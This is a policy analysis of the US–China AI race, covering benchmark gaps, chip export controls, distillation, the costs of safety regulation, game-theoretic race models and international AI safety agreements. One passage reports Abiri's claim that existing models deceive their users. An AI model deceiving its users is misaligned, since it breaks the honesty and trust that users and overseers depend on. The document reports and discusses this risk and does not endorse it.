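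The gap's later growth from 12 points to 18 was real, because the test stayed the same. In just over a month, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, even though Zhipu and MiniMax both released new models in early December. In late November, Ahmed (2026) had warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A lag of four to nine months is a reasonable estimate for general ability in the second half of 2026, though the gap is wider in cyberattacks and autonomous research and barely noticeable in everyday conversation.

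### Chips, electricity and use

The American lead is much larger in compute than in models. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that Huxiu cites. That is five times as much as ByteDance's main AI research team and at least 36 times as much as DeepSeek. DeepSeek was only about eight months behind in the spring, so extra compute evidently produces a less than proportional lead in models.

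Chinese factories cannot soon make up the difference. In a Hudson Institute analysis, David Feith writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1–2% as much. Because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, a blockade of the island would threaten much of the output counted as American.

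China has an advantage in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States. Stanford University's AI Index also ranks China ahead in energy infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Abundant power lets a country use less efficient chips in larger numbers, but only if it has enough chips. Electricity will matter more if Chinese chip production grows, or if American data centres have to wait for grid connections.

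China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to the same index. Many of those robots repeat a fixed movement and use little AI, so the figure is a better measure of automation than of AI's spread. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that the factories still give China an advantage because cheap open models help them adopt AI, and their use of it produces real-world data. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, also sees China's strength in robots and manufacturing. If Jeffrey Ding is right that wide use matters more than invention, Washington should worry most about China's use of AI in industry.

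Chinese models are also popular with people who want to run a model themselves. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe widespread global adoption of Chinese open-weight models, and CAISI credited DeepSeek in an earlier evaluation with part of a rapid rise in the use of Chinese AI. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

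Download counts, however, exaggerate the Chinese position. The strongest American models are closed and can't be downloaded, so the counts leave out their users. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same file hundreds of times, and a company may download a model once and serve it to a million people.

### How a lead shrinks

Catching up is easier than leading because once one laboratory has shown that a method works, others can skip the experiments that failed and learn much of what they need from published papers. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers and that the United States attracts the most talented. However, the AI Index found that the migration of AI talent to the United States had dropped by 89%.

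AI capabilities spread fastest through open-weight models. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. An American lead over countries that build no frontier models is therefore also short, provided those countries can get the compute to run the open-weight models they download.

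Smuggling is one way around China's shortage of chips. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Until November, they could rent it without bringing any chips into China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, though only some of those chips may have reached China.

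### The dispute over distillation

A developer can distil a rival's model by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work. Because the rival sees only paying customers, the developer can hide by spreading its questions over many accounts. In testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Chan noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all documented such campaigns.

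On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

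The dispute is now over how much distillation has narrowed the American lead. Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that, according to an American official, Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

In cyber tests, Kimi K3 never achieved full control of a target program in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. American companies train their public models to refuse such work, so a developer copying their answers would learn little about it. The Decoder thinks the result supports the accusation that Moonshot distilled an American model, but the result would look the same if Moonshot had concentrated on ordinary programming. Distillation also cannot easily explain why Kimi K3 was better at building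 web pages than the model it was supposedly distilled from.

scaling01 looked for traces in the speed of progress and found that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025. The author does not regard this as strong evidence of distillation, since followers usually find progress easier and may also have trained for the tests. A better test is coming. American companies have begun to block distillation and conceal more of their models' output, Huxiu reports, so if distillation was the main cause of the catch-up, the lag should grow over the next year. Its growth since October fits that prediction, but several major American releases in November are enough to explain it.

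### Chip export controls in 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence for the sale of chips above set performance levels to certain countries. Its policy on licence applications matters as much as its list of chips. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses nearly all applications, while under case-by-case review it may approve a sale with conditions. The controls also cover resale from other countries, and in May BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is.

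In January, BIS eased its policy on Nvidia's H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists further conditions, including sufficient supply in the United States and checks on who will use the chips remotely. However, a Chinese company could still rent chips it could not buy by using a foreign data centre. A bill to stop this had passed only the House of Representatives, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

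BIS closed much of that gap itself on 16 November. The new rule requires foreign data centres that serve companies from China and other listed countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Exporters need additional licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain them.

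The rule took effect immediately, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the date as 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The leaders made no breakthrough on chips at the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Days earlier, Trump had suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Enforcement therefore depends partly on diplomacy, which makes it hard for Chinese buyers and American allies to predict. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) expects Washington's policy to remain somewhere between bargaining over the controls and fully enforcing them.

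### Have the controls worked?

Export controls have almost certainly limited China's compute. Feith notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained about shortages, which looser rules would quickly ease. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

The effect of the chip controls is harder to find in the models. BIS presumed denial of export licences for three years before January 2026, yet in July Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by about five months, less than the seven-month average since 2023. Chinese laboratories made up for scarce chips by renting computing power, distilling other models and writing more efficient software, which Chan says they do largely out of necessity. The gap might have closed completely without the controls, but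 nobody can observe what would have happened.

Chinese developers may be reaching the limits of efficiency. In the spring, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. By December, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 15 points higher. These are different companies and tests, and prices include profit, so the comparison shows only that Chinese models are no longer reliably cheaper.

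Opponents warn that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, and there is some evidence for this. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman) reports that Chinese chips have improved on several measures of speed and data transfer. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) reports that ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the Chinese memory maker CXMT. But Beijing was subsidising a domestic chip industry long before the controls, and China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia. The controls have probably made self-sufficiency more urgent for China without bringing it close. They therefore delay China, and the value of that delay depends on what happens in the next few years.

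### Will AI-assisted research lengthen the lead?

The American lead could matter a great deal if better models speed up their developers' work. Huxiu reports that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of Anthropic's model-development tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher's AI agents did 5.7 working days' worth of work per day in October, up from half a day's worth in May.

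OpenAI's research output has grown more slowly than its use of AI agents. Its active researchers ran only 1.68 times as many experiments in the four weeks to 18 October as in 2025, although their agents' working time had risen elevenfold since May. OpenAI also reported in November that its agents, working unaided, failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

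Chinese laboratories can use AI assistants too. Any laboratory can download Kimi K3, which matched Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI experiments run faster. Until July, Chinese models were catching up on the Artificial Analysis index even though American researchers had better assistants, which suggests that AI assistance alone does not decide the race.

On balance, compute still favours a longer lead, because testing new ideas takes chips and American laboratories have many more of them. Outsiders may also underestimate the lead because American laboratories keep some of their strongest models private, as scaling01 suspects they did in July. But the evidence that the lead is now growing comes mostly from about six weeks of scores on one index, and a Chinese release that regained the lost six points would weaken that evidence considerably.

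## Does safety regulation cost a country its lead, and does acting jointly change that?

If the United States leads China by only four to nine months, a slow regulator could use up that lead. American politicians and companies often oppose safety rules on this ground. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The evidence supports a narrower worry, that a badly run approval process can delay the largest developers by months, even though the rules cost them little money. A country that regulates alone bears the whole delay, while its rivals enjoy part of the added safety. Joint rules would spread the delay among members, provided that they can stop each other from cheating.

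### The argument premise by premise

The fullest statement of the argument comes from an opponent, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that an extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight could do by removing any risk. He thinks this belief depends on three premises.

- **A durable lead.** A country can turn a burst of unregulated speed into a gap that rivals cannot quickly close.
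- **Costly rules.** Licences, tests and disclosure duties slow developers enough to matter in a race.
- **A net gain in security.** Being first protects a country more than hasty deployment endangers it.

Abiri does not dispute that countries are racing, but he argues that even in a race all three premises are false, so a government that gives up oversight gets nothing lasting in return. The argument for giving up oversight also depends on a premise he does not list, that the rival will keep going at full speed whatever the leader does.

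### How long a lead would last

Abiri's main evidence that a lead in AI doesn't last is how quickly China caught up. In Arena's user ratings, the best American model's advantage fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although American companies had far more computing power and attracted nearly 12 times as much private investment in 2024. Abiri attributes this to falling costs, open publication and researchers who change jobs. He concludes that a country that drops its safeguards for such a lead accepts permanent risks for temporary benefits.

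His figures stop in February 2025, however, and Arena makes the gap look smaller than harder tests do.

The shortness of a lead is also a poor argument for regulation. A country that is five years ahead would still lead after a six-month delay, but one that is six months ahead may lose its whole advantage. Abiri would answer that so brief an advantage is not worth protecting, but that depends on what a government can do with it, and a few months can matter a great deal in cyberattacks.

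A leader that halts for six months may reduce its lead by less than six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. Each month, copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as it gets closer because there is less left to copy. In the model, a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely.

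The 12 months is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to. The model is more informative about a follower with as much compute as the leader, which relies less on copying and catches up in 4.4 months. By this reasoning, chip export controls reduce how much of its lead the United States loses by adopting safety rules, because a rival short of compute takes longer to exploit a pause.

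### What rules cost in money and time

Estimates of what the EU's AI Act costs developers vary widely. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 for a system and up to 17% of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% figure to a 2021 paper by Laurer and colleagues. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) puts the cost for a large general-purpose model at 0.07% to 1.34% of total investment, even under the strictest duties then being discussed.

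Both estimates can be right, because much of the cost is the same for a small project as for a large one. A compliance cost of €400,000 is 17% of a €2.4 million project but 0.4% of a €100 million one. All these figures are forecasts, and The Future Society made its own while arguing for stricter rules. The European Union has since postponed its requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so nobody can yet measure their full cost. But even if the true cost were three times The Future Society's highest estimate, it would be about 4%, which would hardly decide a race in which the leading American laboratories have several times as much compute as their Chinese rivals.

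The delays that regulation causes could matter more than the money it costs. In China, for example, regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while they completed a security assessment, Abiri reports. He reasonably cites the case as evidence that American companies are not racing against unregulated rivals. China's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and content controls.

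A few pages later, however, he writes that most leading Chinese models were approved within weeks once companies had standardised their documents. He does not reconcile this with Baidu's six-month wait. The most likely explanation is that the regulator was still learning how to run the process. Eleven companies had approval within a month of the rules taking effect in August 2023, and by March 2025 China had registered 346 services. The first companies to face a new regulator may therefore wait much longer than later ones, and a government can shorten their wait by preparing its tests before the rules apply.

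In Britain's Zero Energy tests, building the simulated network took far longer than running the attacks on it. Testing a new model may therefore take months instead of days if the test has to be built first.

How much regulation reduces a country's lead also depends on what developers need approval to do. If a company needs approval before releasing a model, it loses sales, but its researchers can keep using the model to build the next one. If it needs approval before training, the research itself slows down. Rules on release therefore reduce the lead less, although they do little about dangers that arise while a company is using a model internally.

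Drug regulation shows that a well-funded regulator can become much faster and may still be slow. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 law on user fees to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. Abiri presents this as evidence that clear procedures and fixed deadlines save time. They do save time compared with a slow regulator, but a 9.9-month review would still be longer than the American lead over China in AI.

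### Innovation under regulation in other industries

Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox", in which companies try out new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40%, and companies that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Cornelli and colleagues found that funding rose by only 15%. Much of the larger figure probably reflects which companies got into the sandbox. The comparison is also with ordinary financial licensing, so it shows that flexible supervision works better than rigid supervision, but not whether it works better than none.

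The evidence from environmental law is broader. The Porter hypothesis holds that well-designed standards prompt innovations that more than repay the cost of complying. For example, California required carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, and Tesla grew while that rule was in force. Abiri writes that an analysis of 58 studies confirms that environmental rules consistently drive innovation. In a footnote, he claims more modestly that strict but flexible rules typically raise productivity. Another review he cites found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. Effects that small would not show that rules either make a country lose its lead or speed up its progress.

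Abiri follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford in blaming Europe's weak technology sector more on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets than on privacy law. People often cite the sector's weakness as an example of regulation harming an economy.

He also concedes that some rules do serious damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering mortgages or other loans. As with the AI Act, costs that are minor for a large company can drive a small one out of a market.

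Abiri's evidence about AI itself is the weakest. He cites IBM's report that common standards for recording where data came from cut its data clearance time by 58% to 62%, but IBM was describing its own internal programme, which no regulator had imposed. He also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main catalyst for growth in the market for digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, not AI.

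### Accidents, trust and adoption

Safety rules can also help a technology spread by making people willing to use it. *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter article on American AI policy from Navigating AI Risks, gives two examples. From the 1960s, new car safety requirements led to airbags, antilock brakes and electronic stability control, often over carmakers' resistance. In 1974, the US Congress limited how much cardholders could lose to credit card fraud. People trusted cards more, and the payment networks, which now bore the losses, built one of the first commercial neural networks to detect fraud.

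The credit card law worked without any approval process. Congress made the companies best able to prevent losses bear them, and let those companies decide how to prevent them. A liability rule like this does not delay releases, which makes it attractive in a race. But it works only if companies can pay for the harm they cause, and no AI developer could pay for a pandemic.

Accidents can reduce adoption of a technology. Investigators found that the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant had neglected basic safety requirements before the 2011 tsunami, and the public backlash devastated Japan's nuclear industry. The newsletter also mentions Concorde, which lost passengers after its only fatal crash and left service in 2003. Concorde is a weaker example because it was already old and expensive.

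If Jeffrey Ding is right that national power comes from using a technology widely, a rule that slows the best laboratories slightly but reassures hospitals and banks enough to adopt AI could strengthen a country. But people took up chatbots very quickly without such reassurance, so distrust is more likely to hold back adoption where mistakes are expensive or dangerous.

### Does being first make a country safer?

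Abiri tests the security premise over three periods, taken from Dario Amodei's 2023 testimony to the US Senate. In the near term, he expects cheap disinformation and cyberattacks. He recommends labeling images with their origin, requiring platforms to disclose how they promote content, and imposing liability for foreseeable harm. In the medium term, AI may help more people make biological weapons, so he wants governments to test models and screen orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, companies may build AI that nobody can control or recall, and only rules that apply before deployment could prevent the damage.

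He also answers three arguments for racing to artificial general intelligence:

- **Democracies should get there first and build in their values.** Abiri replies that others can acquire the system and remove its safeguards, so the first developer soon loses control of how people use it.
- **Safety researchers need the newest models.** He replies that they already have full access to models that deceive their users, and still cannot fix the problem. In 1975 biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed to resume genetic research under graded containment rules after a voluntary pause, which suggests that careful controls need not stop research.
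- **Leaders gain a compounding advantage, while laggards get the leaders' safety discoveries free.** He replies that countries which accepted early rules on nuclear, chemical and biological technology gained lasting advantages, though he does not measure any.

Some of his evidence is wrong or missing. He writes that the weights of Llama 3 leaked within days, but his source is a 2023 article about the first LLaMA model, and Meta released Llama 3's weights itself. He gives no source for the "Orca-2025 incident" he mentions in the same sentence.

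A more important problem is that dangerous capabilities spread across borders, but national rules don't apply abroad. If an American law makes every American laboratory refuse to help with a pathogen, an equally capable foreign open-weight model may still help. His argument therefore supports joint rules more strongly than it supports one country regulating alone. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the same difficulty for Britain. Overly strict British rules might deny people the benefits of AI without much reducing global risk, but without any rules the government would have few ways to protect them.

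### The race model

Competitors may neglect safety even if none of them wants an accident. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) explain why in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a model that later work still builds on. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

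A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains it ε*se*/μ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

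*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. It increases with μ because a team gains little speed by taking risks when capability decides the race.

The result changes if teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (*e*), because it takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. The table below applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to the case μ = 2.

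| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages show whether each factor tends to raise or lower the risk of disaster, but they are not forecasts, and there are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams make a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

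Assuming that the best team always wins may overstate how dangerous information is. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is e^(*mk*) divided by the sum of that term for both states, where e is about 2.718 and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 in *k* gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99% chance when *m* is 50.

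When information about capabilities is public in this version, states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are highly decisive. Openness about capabilities is therefore riskiest if AI soon improves itself so fast that a lead of a few months decides the race.

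Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing the number of teams and the enmity between them, which governments could pursue by merging projects, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims. Joint regulation could reduce enmity among the states that adopt it. But a coalition that exists to defeat an outsider may increase enmity towards that outsider, and in this model that could cancel the benefit.

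### Two states decide whether to test

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. In this account, each country cares about its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any safety work that slows it down looks like a loss.

In this illustrative example, which uses arbitrary units, two states, A and B, each choose whether to test their models before release. A state that tests loses 2 from the delay. If only one state tests, the other takes 3 from it in markets and influence. Each state that skips testing also adds 2 to each state's expected accident losses, because accidents cross borders.

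| Payoff to A, payoff to B | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | −2, −2 | −7, +1 |
| **A skips** | +1, −7 | −4, −4 |

If B tests, A gets −2 by testing and +1 by skipping. If B skips, A gets −7 by testing and −4 by skipping. A therefore does better by 3 if it skips, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip and get −4 each, though each would get −2 if both tested.

A promise to test changes none of these numbers, so each state would still gain 3 by breaking it. A penalty above 3 for skipping tests would make testing each state's best choice. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be above 6. An agreement can also reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the most stable agreement is the one under which defecting first increases a state's chance of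 winning the least.

The expected accident loss matters as much as the penalty. If each state that skipped testing added an expected loss of more than 5, instead of 2, each would test out of self-interest alone, whatever the other did. Two models from 2026 give similar results under more detailed assumptions.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would stop developing superintelligence, assuming that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. It responds to the American Enterprise Institute's objection that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In its model, if the states fear a catastrophe enough, both stop without an agreement. If they fear it somewhat less, both would still rather stop than race, but each needs assurance that the other will stop too. If the leader is well ahead, it may stop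 while the follower keeps going. When the two are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe, both race. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but the model also includes conditions under which a ban would fail.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research, and would end both companies' profits. When the risk is low, the companies always race. When it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, only restraint is stable. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

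Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a time. This differs from the race model because teams in that model choose their level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond when a rival speeds up, and the rival is less likely to try if it expects a response. An agreement with continuing inspection is closer to their model.

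In Gan's model, however, joint restraint lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs less than each country gains from the agreement. It lasts 19 months in the main example and 32 if monitoring costs half as much, but it never starts if monitoring costs twice as much. These durations depend on assumed payoffs, so comparing them is more useful than relying on the exact numbers.

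Now a third state joins and always skips testing. If A and B skip too, each loses 2 from each of the three states' accidents and gets −6. If A and B both test, each loses 2 from testing, 2 from the third state's accidents, and whatever the third state takes from it. A and B still gain by testing if the third state takes less than 2 from each. If it takes 3 from each, as a state that skipped alone did before, they get −7 each and would do better to skip.

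An outsider also makes cheating more tempting, because a member that skips testing avoids losing to the outsider as well. If the outsider takes 1 from each tester, the penalty for skipping has to be above 4 instead of 3. A larger coalition can withstand greater losses to the outsider. Three members that would otherwise all skip are better off all testing if the outsider takes less than 4 from each. But an added member reduces the risk in this way only if it builds dangerous models, because a country without a frontier laboratory adds no accident risk by skipping.

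How much a state outside the joint rules can gain depends largely on how far behind it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rivalry over risky technology, suggests that if a lagging state is not very capable, or the rivalry is only moderate, it will not use a dangerous technology before it catches up.

### What companies save under common rules

Governments also have an economic reason to align their rules, whether or not a race is dangerous. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* argues that differing rules force companies to build several versions of a product and to collect and store their data in different ways. The burden falls hardest on small companies. Suppose that a test costs €100,000 and a company wants to sell a product that cost €2 million to develop in ten countries. If each country requires its own test, testing costs €1 million, or half the cost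 of development. If all ten accept one test, testing costs only 5% of that amount. For a model that cost €1 billion, the same saving is less than 0.1% of the development cost.

Common rules can also create larger markets for specialists. Brookings imagines a product that combines a language model from Canada, video analysis from Japan and network analysis from France. One country may have too few customers to support a company that makes only one of these parts, but the company may survive if it can sell across countries on the same terms. Governments would also save money by sharing audit methods and sandbox trial results instead of each producing its own.

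Companies' complaints about regulation are often about differences between jurisdictions' rules. According to Abiri, OpenAI warned Washington that a "patchwork" of state laws could slow innovation, and Google asked for a single national framework for frontier models. Both companies also wanted lighter rules, but the burden of complying with a patchwork is a reason to align rules across borders as well as within the United States.

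Brookings wrote its analysis when the AI Act was still a proposal, so it describes expected savings rather than measured ones. It also quotes a forecast that AI will add 16%, or $13 trillion, to global output by 2030, but that figure is for AI as a whole, not the gain from common rules. Common rules also have a drawback: if ten countries adopt the same bad test, they all suffer from it and can't compare different tests to see which works best. Countries can avoid much of this problem by accepting each other's test results while keeping their own rules, and Brookings does not recommend complete harmonisation.

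These savings give companies a reason to support joint rules, but they do not stop a state from cheating in a race. In the two-state example, if a common test cut the cost of testing from 2 to 1, the gain from skipping it would fall from 3 to 2. Both states would still skip the test, though a penalty just above 2 would now deter them.

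## What safety rules have like-minded states agreed?

The European Union's AI Act is the only agreement on AI safety among like-minded states that lets officials fine a company for breaking it. The others consist of principles, company reports, shared testing methods and a treaty that is not yet in force. The United States has joined most of these, but its binding rules on frontier models come from individual U.S. states.

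### Principles and company reports

The oldest of these agreements is among the weakest. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI. They cover benefit to people, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves dangerously. By then 47 governments, counting the EU as one, had adopted the principles. They impose no duties on companies or penalties on governments. The G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the same text within weeks of their adoption, so they evidently committed governments to little. Their most practical effect has been on definitions. The AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty both define an "AI system" in nearly the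 OECD's words, which removes one source of disagreement between their regulators.

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed the Hiroshima code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, including assessing risks before release and sharing information about incidents. It is voluntary, and the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor it. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a standard set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD does not certify or endorse participating companies, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

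The first round produced 25 reports, from companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The total was still 25 in May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The OECD's analysis of the reports, reposted in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test their systems. The companies wrote the answers themselves, so the finding is better evidence of their claims than of their practices.

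In late May 2026 more than 50 organisations pledged to complete a simpler questionnaire that the OECD had launched to attract smaller ones. The OECD (2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among them, along with the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google were not on the list but can still report at any time. Most of the newcomers do not build frontier models, so governments will learn little from their reports about the most dangerous systems.

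### The summit declarations

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together but accepted no rules.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, had the most lasting effect on companies. Sixteen developers, one of them Chinese, promised to publish safety frameworks before the following summit. In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. No government could enforce either promise, and several signatories missed the deadline. But the leading American laboratories did publish frameworks, and lawmakers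 in Brussels and California later made such documents compulsory.

About 60 countries and organisations signed the Paris declaration of February 2025, which dealt more with inclusion and sustainability than with catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Both returned for the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). By then, according to the Carnegie Endowment, the summits' focus had moved from the existential risks of frontier AI to its practical impact.

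The AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted a declaration that uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "safety". Its paragraph on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, industry-led measures and "appropriate policy frameworks". The declaration had 91 endorsements within days, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Iran, Israel and the United States, which were at war nine days after the date on the text, all endorsed it. The summits have gained signatories as their declarations have become less demanding, and an endorsement is now almost no evidence of whether a state would accept a common safety rule.

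### The network of safety institutes

Some of the governments that met at Bletchley set up public bodies to test AI models, and in November 2024 these bodies formed a network. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Neither China nor India belongs. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

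The network cannot require a company to submit a model or require a member to act on a bad result. Its work is technical, and mutual recognition would depend on that work. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Two competent teams can therefore get different results from the same model unless they agree on a method.

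In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, the members agreed that evaluators should state the purpose of a test in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty and consider different languages. They did not agree on whether a test needs a "risk model", an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. They also left open how to test a complete AI product, not only the model inside it, and how much detail to publish about dangerous tests, since it might help an attacker.

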